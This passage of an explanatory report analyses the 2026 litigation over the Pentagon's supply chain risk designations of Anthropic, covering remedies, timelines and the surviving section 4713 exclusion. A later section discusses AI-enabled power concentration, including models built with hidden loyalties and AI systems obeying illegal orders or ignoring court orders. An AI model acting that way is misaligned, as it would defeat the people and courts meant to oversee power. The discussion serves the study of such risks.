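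The accord's known terms look like oversight, since they concern safety, apply to six companies at once and resemble measures that several labs and legislators already support. Agreement among competitors can also be useful, because each may be willing to pay for audits only if the others do. But the companies may also have signed under pressure. All of them had seen what happened to Anthropic, and some sell to the Pentagon or need export licences. The law firms' deals in 2025 showed that companies will sign to avoid a penalty they could probably have defeated in court.

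The most useful evidence of whether the commitments are voluntary would be what happens to a company that declines to make them. If it keeps its contracts and licences and only has to answer questions about safety, the commitments are meaningfully voluntary. If its export applications stall the following week, the commitments are not voluntary, but the company may still have trouble proving that its refusal caused the delay.

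## What does a company gain by winning?

A company that beats the government in court usually gets an order requiring officials to stop, but no money. How much the order helps depends on how early it comes, which measures it covers, and whether officials can lawfully do the same thing again.

| Remedy | What it does | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | Postpones an agency's action while the case runs | Does not bring back customers who have already left |
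| Preliminary injunction | Forbids officials to enforce a measure while the case runs | An appeals court can lift it, and the company may still lose |
| Vacatur | Cancels an agency's action | The agency can make a new decision |
| Remand without vacatur | Returns the decision to the agency for repair | The penalty stays in force in the meantime |
| Permanent injunction | Forbids officials to enforce or revive a measure, on pain of contempt | Officials can still act against the company for lawful reasons |
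| Damages | Compensates for past losses | The APA does not allow them, and other routes are narrow |

In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), issued on 26 March, Judge Lin granted an injunction against all the measures before her. She also granted a stay under section 705 of the APA, which postponed the effective date of Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. The government had until 6 April to certify that it was complying. Anthropic had to post a bond of only $100, as security in case a higher court found that the order had wrongly harmed the government.

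In August, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the final relief in a separate order. She declared the measures unlawful and permanently barred the government from enforcing them. She vacated the section 3252 designation and sent it back to the Pentagon. She also vacated Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic and the steps civilian agencies had taken to carry out the President's directive.

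The government had asked for remand without vacatur, which would have left the designation in force while the Pentagon corrected its errors. Courts in the Ninth Circuit decide such requests by weighing how serious the agency's errors are against how much disruption vacatur would cause. The appeals court once left a flawed environmental decision in force because cancelling it would have been "economically disastrous" and might have caused blackouts. Judge Lin saw no such danger, since her injunction had blocked the designation for five months and the government could not point to any resulting harm. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the section 4713 exclusion was keeping Claude out of contractors' defence work during those months. Her other reason, that the Pentagon could not repair a designation the statute did not allow, is stronger. The Pentagon could fix a missing hearing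 by holding one, as the D.C. Circuit told it to do for Hesai.

She added an injunction because vacatur alone would have left the President's directive standing. Agencies could have resumed carrying it out the next day, and the government had refused to promise that they would not. One odd gap in the injunction is that it does not cover what the Federal Housing Finance Agency does as conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies it controls. The government had raised this point in its brief, and Anthropic did not respond to it.

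### Relief for one company at a time

In June 2025 the Supreme Court limited how many people an injunction can protect. Several judges had issued nationwide injunctions against the President's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States. In *Trump v. CASA*, the Court held, 6–3, that judges probably have no power to issue an injunction broader than the plaintiffs need for complete relief.

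This does Anthropic little harm, since the measures named only Anthropic. An order that fully protects one plaintiff can also help other people. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who wrote the opinion, gave the example of a neighbour who plays loud music all night. If one resident gets a court order to turn the music down, the other residents benefit too. Similarly, Judge Lin could not free Anthropic from the ban on contractors doing business with it without also freeing the contractors to do so.

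*CASA* matters more to the next AI company. If the Pentagon designates a second lab for refusing the same contract term, that lab will have to bring its own case. It can cite Judge Lin's reasoning, but her order does not protect it. The Court left open whether judges may still use the APA to strike down a general rule for everyone. So if the Pentagon wrote a regulation treating every refusal of "any lawful use" as a supply chain risk, one successful challenge might remove it for the whole industry. Officials can avoid this by sending each company its own letter.

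### Who pays for the lost business?

Two other rulings from 2025 make it harder to recover money from a cancelled contract. In *Department of Education v. California*, eight states challenged the department's decision to end teacher-training grants, and a judge in Boston temporarily restored the payments. The Supreme Court put his order on hold in April by a 5–4 vote. The majority thought the APA probably does not let a district judge enforce a contractual obligation to pay money. Congress gave such claims to the Court of Federal Claims, a specialised court in Washington.

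That August, in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, the Court divided a single case between the two courts. The National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, had adopted guidance against supporting certain subjects, including diversity and gender identity, and then ended grants on those subjects. Justice Barrett cast the deciding vote on both halves. A district judge could cancel the guidance, but the researchers would probably have to challenge the grant terminations in the Court of Federal Claims. Both rulings were emergency orders, issued quickly and without full argument, but the Court expects lower courts to follow them.

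A district judge can therefore lift an AI company's blacklisting without getting the company paid for a cancelled contract. Suppose an agency bars Larkfield Systems, the invented software firm, and also ends its $300,000 contract with two-thirds of the work still to do. A district judge can cancel the bar, but to get paid, Larkfield must first submit a claim to the agency's contracting officer. If the officer refuses, Larkfield can go to the Court of Federal Claims or a board that hears contract disputes. If the agency ended the contract for its own convenience, Larkfield would recover the value of the work it had done and some costs of winding up, but not the profit on the rest. It could get more by proving that the agency acted in bad faith, which requires very strong evidence.

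The two routes can also interfere with each other. A federal statute generally prevents the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a case while the same company has a suit over the same facts pending in another court. Larkfield would have to decide whether it needed the bar lifted or the money first. A lab that sells through another company's platform, as Anthropic did with much of its defence work, faces a further problem, because a subcontractor usually has no contract with the government to sue on.

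A company also cannot easily sue the officials themselves. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), an innkeeper said that a Border Patrol agent had thrown him to the ground and, after he complained, prompted a tax audit of him. The Supreme Court held that people cannot get damages from federal officers for First Amendment retaliation. A company that wins can recover its lawyers' fees if the government's position was not "substantially justified", but only if it has no more than 500 employees and a net worth of no more than $7 million. This rule would help Larkfield but not a frontier AI lab.

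Judge Lin ordered no payment to Anthropic and treated the lack of an adequate money remedy as a reason to grant an injunction.

### Six months in court

Anthropic's cases moved quickly for litigation against the government. The Pentagon's removal of Claude moved at about the same speed.

| Date in 2026 | Days after the posts of 27 February | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | 27 | Judge Lin issues the first injunction |
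| 2 April | 34 | The injunction takes effect after a seven-day delay |
| 8 April | 40 | The D.C. Circuit refuses to pause the section 4713 exclusion |
| 27 August | 181 | Judge Lin gives final judgment |
| 1 September | 186 | The 180 days in the removal memorandum of 5 March run out |
| 25 September | 210 | The D.C. Circuit rules for the government |

Trump and Hegseth had each allowed the Pentagon up to six months to stop using Claude. Judge Lin issued her judgment on the last day of that period. It came five days before the deadline in the chief information officer's memorandum, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling came 24 days after it.

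MeriTalk gives a later deadline of 29 September, which is 180 days after the injunction took effect on 2 April, so the Pentagon may have restarted the count under a new instruction. MeriTalk attributes the deadline to the President's directive, but Judge Lin had blocked that directive, so the Pentagon needed another basis, such as section 4713 or its ordinary freedom to change suppliers. Even if the later deadline is correct, the D.C. Circuit ruled only four days before it.

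By September, a court victory would have done little for Anthropic's direct sales to the military. Michael said in June that the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers and was installing OpenAI's and Google's models on its classified networks with minimal disruption. No court had ordered the Pentagon to keep Claude, and a judge who cancelled the exclusion in September could not have made it switch back. Anthropic could still have gained the right to bid for new work and to supply other contractors.

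The early orders mattered so much because both courts took about half a year to reach a final decision, and the delay helped whichever side had won the early order. In California, the government's measures applied in full for 34 days, and Anthropic then had protection while the judge studied the record. In the D.C. Circuit, the exclusion stayed in effect throughout.

### What the measures cost Anthropic

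The main evidence of harm comes from sworn statements by Anthropic's own executives. They said investors and customers were worried, and forecast that the company would lose at least half of its Pentagon-related revenue and billions of dollars overall. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit in its emergency request that contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars were at risk, according to Krumins and Ligon.

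In California, the government offered no figures of its own but argued that events had disproved the forecast. As the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised the argument, Anthropic "continues to speak freely", its valuation had risen, and it had not yet lost its federal contracts. Judge Lin discounted these points, along with the company's revenue growth, because they reflected the protection it had received from her injunction.

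She is right that the forecast never got a fair test, because it assumed that every measure would stay in force and most of them stopped after five weeks. But this also means that nobody has confirmed it. A company asking for an emergency order has every reason to describe the worst case, and Anthropic's growth suggests that most of its private customers were not frightened for long. Its revenue from defence contractors since April would be more useful evidence, because the section 4713 exclusion has applied to their Pentagon work all along. If that revenue had fallen by half while sales elsewhere rose, the forecast would look sound for the customers it mainly concerned.

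It is also unclear whether the government ended the contracts. It told Judge Lin in the summer that it had not, but Krumins and Ligon write that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts after the designation. Both could be true if the government meant civilian agencies' contracts, or agreements the Pentagon had only stopped using.

Other companies were affected too. TechNet and three other trade associations told the D.C. Circuit that their members had spent weeks trying to work out what the social media posts and the formal notices required. Many had used Claude to help build products they sold to the government and did not know whether they had to rebuild them. These companies had no part in the dispute over contract terms, and neither court could compensate them.

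### Why the August victory left the exclusion in place

After one of Judge Lin's rulings, Michael posted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" at the department and for the defence industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He had a legal basis for this in the section 4713 exclusion, which Judge Lin had no power to cancel, even though the post sounds like defiance of a court order.

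The government made the same point formally in early September. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) quotes the government's filing in the D.C. Circuit, which described the two designations as "distinct agency actions" with different statutes, scopes and procedures. Anthropic would have difficulty disputing the basic distinction, because its own April brief to the D.C. Circuit (Anthropic (2026)) called section 4713 "a different statutory authority" when listing related cases.

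Michael's statement was still misleading because it didn't tell contractors that a judge had blocked one of the two designations, or that the remaining one did not apply to their private business. In March, Judge Lin had forbidden the Pentagon to issue any communication "in furtherance of" the section 3252 designation. A post about section 4713 does not clearly violate that order, and the order is hard to enforce against a post that names neither statute. In her August ruling, she wrote that the government had been complying with the injunction for more than five months.

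The remaining exclusion has wide effects. TechNet explains that under the purchasing rules, a section 4713 decision covers anything a contractor uses to perform the affected contract. An engineer at an aircraft manufacturer may use Claude to design seats for an airline, but not to write test software for a military jet. The manufacturer has to keep the two kinds of work apart, train its staff and prove to auditors that nobody used Claude on the military work. Dropping Claude altogether may be cheaper. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that after the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to consider doing so.

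Hegseth's post demanded this result, and Judge Lin cancelled the demand as illegal. Contractors may now bring about part of the same result themselves, as a sensible business response to a lawful exclusion. No injunction can stop them, because nobody is ordering them to do it.

### A second decision with better papers

An agency that loses because its reasons were inadequate can usually decide again. The Supreme Court set out the agency's options in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). The case concerned DACA, a programme that gave work permission and protection from deportation to about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. In September 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting Homeland Security Secretary, ended the programme in a short memorandum that relied on the attorney general's view that it was unlawful. After a court found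 her explanation inadequate, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a fuller one with new policy reasons.

The Court ruled 5–4 against the department. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that an agency in this position can either explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision, with new reasons and whatever procedure that requires. Nielsen had chosen to defend Duke's decision, so she could not add reasons that Duke had not used. Duke had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while ending the work permits, or how people had come to rely on the programme. Roberts accepted that the department could end DACA if it did so properly.

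Justice Brett Kavanaugh predicted in his dissent that the only practical result would be some delay. The delay mattered a great deal, because the Trump administration ran out of time to write a better memorandum. In July 2020 another acting Secretary, Chad Wolf, closed the programme to new applicants and shortened renewals while he reconsidered its future. In November a judge in New York found that Wolf did not lawfully hold his office, and in December the department had to accept new applications again. President Biden took office the following month and ordered the department to preserve DACA.

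Other agencies have had time to reach the same result again. The Securities and Exchange Commission did so in the *Chenery* litigation, and Mayorkas's second decision to end the asylum programme survived in the Supreme Court. A company that wins because an agency gave inadequate reasons therefore gains months or years, and the value of that time depends on what changes during it. DACA's recipients benefited from a change of president. A contractor might find other customers, or the official who disliked it might leave.

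Hegseth would need new facts about sabotage to redo the section 3252 designation while Judge Lin's judgment stands. Judge Lin also barred further retaliation. Under section 4713, his refusal in June to reconsider was already close to the second decision that *Regents* recommends, and he won. If the full D.C. Circuit cancelled the exclusion only because the notice came late, he could send a notice, wait for the reply and exclude Anthropic for a third time. A ruling that adopted Judge Henderson's reading of "manipulate" would help Anthropic much more, because he could not fix that defect with paperwork.

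### What Anthropic got for its trouble

The first injunction was probably Anthropic's most valuable gain. It lifted the government-wide ban and the threat to contractors' private business while customers were still deciding whether to leave. It also gave civilian agencies legal cover to work with the company again, and the talks about Mythos followed within weeks. Mythos's ability to find security flaws may have mattered more than the injunction, since officials had their own reasons to want such a tool. But an agency would have had difficulty explaining the project while under a presidential instruction to stop using all Anthropic technology.

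The lawsuit also forced the government to produce its file. Until then, a customer could reasonably assume that the Pentagon knew something alarming about Claude that it could not disclose. The public file contained no such information. The government also made concessions about the technology, and a cautious bank or hospital can rely on them whatever the D.C. Circuit does next.

Publicity may have helped in Congress too. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of the July hearing, reports that next year's defence bill would bar the Pentagon from designating a domestic company as a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. How much the court record influenced the drafters is unclear, since they could also have read Hegseth's post. Such a ban would do more for the next company than Judge Lin's judgment, because it would apply to every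 domestic supplier without a new lawsuit. But if Congress amended only section 3252, a Secretary could still use section 4713, as Hegseth did.

Despite these gains, Anthropic has lost much of its place in the military market. Its competitors have spent months installing their models on classified networks, training users and connecting the models to other software. If Anthropic eventually wins in the D.C. Circuit, it will return as a bidder trying to displace those competitors.

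## Would these safeguards hold if a government used AI to concentrate power?

Anthropic went to court mainly to protect its business. Some researchers think a lab's freedom to refuse government demands could matter far beyond its business, because AI may one day do the work of the soldiers and officials that every government depends on. They worry about power concentration, in which one person or a small group gains control over a state or society and others can no longer check them.

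### Soldiers and officials who refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the main argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. A president who wants to stay in office illegally needs soldiers to control the streets, police to make arrests and civil servants to run the ministries, and he fails if enough of them refuse. Once AI can do those jobs, he needs far fewer people to cooperate.

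AI could help someone concentrate power in several ways. A head of state could fill the army and the civil service with AI systems that obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that appear to serve the public. A small group could also get sole access to the best models for hacking, planning and weapons design before anyone else had a defence.

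People who refuse orders can check a leader's power, as South Korea shows. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag lawmakers out, and that he had not done it. Yoon denied giving the order. The lawmakers voted 190–0 to end martial law less than three hours after it began. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon four months later, which would have been too late if the soldiers had cleared the chamber.

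Dario Amodei made a related argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from 26 January, a month before Hegseth's ultimatum (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). His central demand, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, is that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like the autocracies they oppose. He gave two examples in a June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. An automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to question, and a surveillance system could work out people's private thoughts from data that anybody can buy. He warned that either could happen very quickly or in secret.

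Both examples are forecasts, but surveillance is closer to being possible than lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare. Surveillance needs much less new technology, because agencies already have the data and language models are good at reading it.

### What a supplier's refusal can do

In their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT asked the D.C. Circuit to accept a brief on surveillance. They argued that agencies buy sensitive data about Americans from commercial brokers, and that no statute stops them from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. Intelligence agencies also take a narrow view of how far the Constitution protects data that people have shared with companies. If the groups are right, "all lawful uses" includes some surveillance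 that most people would assume is illegal. Until now, the government has had too few analysts to read everything it could buy. A capable model removes that limit, so a supplier that refuses to provide one can protect people from surveillance that the law allows.

A supplier can also sue when the people under surveillance can't. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they thought the government was listening to their calls with contacts abroad. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they could not sue because they could not show that it was listening. A lab that loses its contracts for refusing a demand can easily show that it was harmed, and its lawsuit may reveal what the government asked for.

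The lab's lawsuit protects the lab, but Judge Lin's order left the Pentagon free to get a model without the two prohibitions from another supplier. Administrative law can keep a company in business after it refuses the government, but the public benefits only if the refusal changes what the government can do.

### A demand, a threat and a willing rival

Tarnbrook is an invented frontier AI lab whose model several agencies use. Nine months before an election, the President's aides ask it for a version without restrictions. They want to combine location records, tax files and social media posts into a profile of each person who organises protests. Tarnbrook's usage policy forbids such profiling. The court times in the table come from the Anthropic dispute, in which both courts moved quickly.

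| Step | Main safeguard | How long it takes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aides demand an unrestricted model | Tarnbrook's freedom not to sell | Days | A company willing to lose the contract |
| They threaten to blacklist it | The First Amendment, if the threat is meant to suppress speech | Days | A record of the conversation |
| An agency head designates it a supply chain risk | Statutory conditions, due process, review of the reasons | About four to six weeks for a first court order | An independent court and a company that can afford to fight |
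| The government loses and appeals | The court's order, backed by contempt | Six or seven months for final rulings | Officials who obey |
| Agencies switch to a rival | None, if the rival agrees | Days to sign, months to install | Other labs that also refuse |
| Agencies build the profiles | Privacy statutes, the Constitution, inspectors general, Congress | Often years | Somebody who knows about it and can prove it |

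At the first step, the aides would be foolish to mention protesters when they can ask for "any lawful use", as the Pentagon did. Tarnbrook then has to decide whether to give up a large customer over a use that may never happen. If it sues later, the file may contain nothing about protests.

The government is most likely to get its way through threats. A large lab can easily pay its lawyers, but it may lose far more in sales while its customers wait to see who wins. Its investors will notice too. Anthropic has had public shareholders since November, and its shares have already fallen below their initial price at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A board in that position could decide in good faith that the fight isn't worth it. A start-up with one big government contract would have little choice but to give in.

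Suppose Tarnbrook refuses and the agency head designates it. If he attacks the company's politics, as Hegseth's posts did, a judge may block him within a month. If he uses section 4713 and soberly argues that the company's restrictions get in the way of border security, the D.C. Circuit's September ruling lets him exclude the company at once and hear its objections afterwards. If the case moved at the pace of Anthropic's, a final ruling would come about two months before the election.

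Suppose Tarnbrook wins anyway. A judge has no staff to send into the agency, and the marshals who enforce federal court orders belong to the Justice Department. The order works because a lawyer tells the agency head to comply, a purchasing officer puts Tarnbrook back on the list and a technician unblocks its software. In the California case, people in such jobs complied for more than five months. If AI systems that answer to the President's office did those jobs, there might be nobody to object to ignoring the judge. The coup argument therefore applies to ordinary administrative law sooner than it may seem to, because a government could automate its purchasing and legal offices long before it had a robot army.

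AI could also weaken the requirement to give reasons. Michael's four-page memorandum failed in California partly because it discussed no milder measures and got the technology wrong. A good model could draft two hundred pages in an afternoon, covering every alternative and answering each objection. Judges learn something from an agency's reasons partly because many people have to work on them, and some leave emails that suggest a pretext, as the Commerce Department's staff did in the census case. A Secretary who writes the file alone with a model leaves fewer such records, so pretext would become harder to prove. The effect on false technical claims may be small, because judges and companies can use the same tools to look for errors.

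The biggest weakness in these safeguards is that the government could switch to Tarnbrook's rival. The Pentagon had moved most of its work from Anthropic to other suppliers before either court gave its final ruling, and a court victory for Tarnbrook would not undo a similar switch. The aides may not even need a willing lab. Makers of open-weight models cannot control what users do with them, so the aides could download one and retrain it to stop refusing.

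Tarnbrook's refusal would still delay the aides by some months and make their effort much less secret. That helps somewhat if an election is coming, because reporters and Congress can ask why the government wanted the restrictions gone. It helps much less if the next election is three years away or Congress isn't interested.

### The argument against a company veto

The Pentagon's supporters also worry about unaccountable power, but they see it in the company. If a lab's chief executive can forbid an operation that the President, Congress and the courts would all allow, he has more control over it than they do. AFPI argued in its brief that a supplier that can withhold, alter or put conditions on a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a ‘Supply Chain Risk’*, Eastman (2026) welcomed the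 September ruling, arguing that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

In September 2022, Ukraine asked Elon Musk to switch on his Starlink satellite internet service near Crimea so its naval drones could attack the Russian fleet. He refused, saying he did not want his company to be complicit in a major escalation. He may have been right about the danger, but a businessman with no public office made the decision. A military that runs its planning, logistics and intelligence on one company's model would depend on that company for much more than internet access.

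Private control of AI can also concentrate power. In his June essay, Amodei compares this risk to the East India Company, which came to govern much of India, and says that AI cannot safely be left entirely to governments or to companies. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about lab leaders as well as presidents. An executive who controls a model's training is unusually well placed to give it a hidden loyalty, which could do the most harm if the model were sold to the armed forces. Seen this way, the Pentagon's fear of a poisoned update is sensible, even though it had no evidence that Anthropic would supply one. Anyone who wants labs to be free to refuse the government should also want outsiders to inspect what the labs deliver.

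How close a company's refusal comes to a veto depends mostly on how many other suppliers the government has. Anthropic could not stop the Pentagon from doing anything, because Google and OpenAI sold it comparable models. If one lab were far ahead of the rest, or if replacing its model would take years, its refusal would be close to a veto, and AFPI's argument would be much harder to answer. A refusal is therefore easiest to defend when the government can buy from another supplier, which is also when it has the least effect.

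It also matters whether the supplier is open about the limits it sets. The Pentagon had accepted both of Anthropic's prohibitions in its contract and could plan around them. A limit that the developer hides until a commander runs into it is a betrayal, and the law should treat it as one. Judge Henderson comes close to making this distinction by reading section 4713 to cover deception but not open refusal.

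The democratic argument is strongest where Congress has considered a use and allowed it. It is weaker where officials rely on Congress's silence, and weaker still when the programme is secret, because then the executive's own lawyers decide what is lawful and nobody argues the other side. A company's usage policy is still a poor substitute for a statute. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the 2025 negotiations without public debate, and it could have given up the last two. Amodei seems to accept this, since he asks Congress to ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and to stop agencies from getting around privacy law by buying data.

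### A government power to stop dangerous models

The procedures that protect an AI lab from a vindictive cabinet secretary also protect careless labs by slowing new safety rules. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office found that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had taken more than seven years, on average, to issue a new standard, partly because it needed enough evidence for the standard to survive a court challenge. A lab that delayed a safety rule by even one year could release several new models in the meantime.

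The Niskanen Center, a think tank, thinks well-designed procedure can check autocracy. It blames much of the delay on statutes that Congress has added to the APA's basic requirements since the 1960s. The basic requirements can work fast. *The False Choice Between Creating Abundance and Constraining Autocracy* gives the example of a wind farm that was 80 per cent complete when the Trump administration tried to stop its construction, and a court blocked the attempt within a month. A safety regulator could therefore keep the duty to give reasons and the right to sue without taking on years of extra analysis.

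Amodei has asked for such a regulator. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined principles for a law on frontier AI. He proposed that the government should be able to block a dangerous model's release, training or use inside the company, under a "well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes the result as something close to a licence to train.

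Amodei wants to give the government more power even though it has just blacklisted his company. The government had already stopped two of Anthropic's models in June with an export control letter, and Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) concluded that it now had both the power and the willingness to do so. A statute could at least define when it may block a model. Amodei's June essay limited the blocking power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He also wanted outside testers and protection against political favouritism. Without such limits, officials could easily use the power to coerce companies. An official could hold up a lab's new model until the lab accepted "any lawful use", and describe the delay as a safety review.

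A draft bill that Anthropic gave to congressional offices, and that leaked in October, had the opposite problem. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026). A judge in Washington would decide, and could halt the model for 45 days (Rijo, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, 2026). *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and argued that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now.

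Much of the difficulty comes from the word "imminent". A model that can help an amateur make a dangerous virus is a serious risk from the day it is released, but no official could say who would do so or when. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft translated the company's earlier ideas for a few offices and left out some of what it wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that people take a circulated draft as what its author is asking for. Anthropic then promised to revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Amodei's November principles go further than the draft, and Parekh notes that they would let an agency stop training even without an imminent risk.

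Deadlines can also weaken a safeguard. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework in which CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, must evaluate each model before release but cannot block it. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway, so the rule depends on CAISI having enough staff to finish on time. The policy researcher Helen Toner told Axios that an approval step just before release would come under heavy pressure to finish quickly. She would rather have officials assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter. That would also cover models that a company uses internally and never releases.

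Amodei uses the Federal Aviation Administration as his comparison, and aviation law has a useful answer to the problem of speed. In an emergency, the agency can suspend a pilot's or an airline's certificate immediately. The holder then has 48 hours to ask a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether there is an emergency, and the board must answer within five days. The board has 60 days to decide the whole appeal, and the losing side can go to court. An AI regulator could similarly stop a training run immediately and send the lab the test results the next day. Outside experts would then review the emergency within a week of the stop. They would need access to the model and enough computing power to repeat the tests, which is demanding but practical.

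Officials should need less evidence to halt a model briefly than to make a lab hand one over. If they halt a safe model by mistake, the lab loses time and money but they can lift the order, whereas no court can be sure of getting back an unrestricted model that they wrongly obtained. Officials can still use a halt as a political weapon, particularly if one lab has to stop while its competitors carry on. To help prevent this, the agency should have to run the same test on every model of similar ability, and it should not be allowed to ask for anything unrelated to the danger in return for lifting the order. Both rules would have made the June halt much easier to judge.

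Leaving these safeguards to the labs would avoid the risk of abuse by officials, but competition tends to weaken voluntary limits. Amodei recommends that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's own wait is 14 days.

### Proposals to change the law

Several proposals would change the safeguards in the Tarnbrook example. They are at very different stages, and some are only a paragraph in an essay.

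| Proposal | What it would fix | What it would leave open | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar the Pentagon from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms | Punishment by designation | Quiet non-renewal, and section 4713 if the ban covers only section 3252 | Reported in July as part of next year's defence bill |
| Limit Defense Production Act priority orders to declared emergencies | Compulsion over an ordinary contract dispute | The President declares the emergency | A House committee approved it 41–0 in April |
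| Stop agencies from buying data that would otherwise need a warrant | The gap that makes some AI surveillance lawful | Data that agencies collect themselves | The House passed such a bill in 2024, but the Senate never voted on it |
| Make autonomous weapons answer to courts and Congress | Dependence on officials who obey | Civilian systems | Amodei's June essay |
| Give people facing government action access to equally capable AI | Unequal resources in a dispute | An official who has already decided | Amodei's June essay |

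The wording of the defence bill provision could still change. To protect open refusals completely, Congress could also write Judge Henderson's reading into section 4713, so that the section applies only where there is deception or an intent to subvert a system. It could then give the Pentagon a separate way to remove a model with openly stated restrictions from contractors' work, without accusing the supplier of wrongdoing and on the same terms for every supplier.

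Amodei suggests putting the right to AI advice into the APA or reading it into due process. The right would help someone like Larkfield's founder, who may have 30 days to answer a file that a model produced in an hour, far more than it would help a lab that already has the best models. Under his more ambitious proposal for weapons, a court or legal review panel might control an off switch, or developers might train the weapons to recognise a valid court order. Relying on training would mean relying on the developer's honesty, which the Pentagon also worries about. In *Locked Down*, Leicht proposes spreading the powers over AI security more widely, among intelligence and civilian agencies, Congress, and groups outside government. An official would then need several independent bodies to go along with an abuse, much as a ruler without AI needs soldiers and civil servants to cooperate.

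Any of the bills needs the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expects the administration to veto whatever AI regulation the new Democratic Congress passes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now cooperate. Amodei's own plan has had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). A provision in the defence bill is more likely to pass than a separate bill, because Congress passes the defence bill every year and overrode Trump's veto of it in January 2021.

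Even if the law protected labs that refuse, the President's aides could still use Tarnbrook's rival. A ban on the use itself would prevent this, at least on paper, because it would apply whichever company supplied the model. Enforcing the ban would require someone to find out that the government was breaking it.
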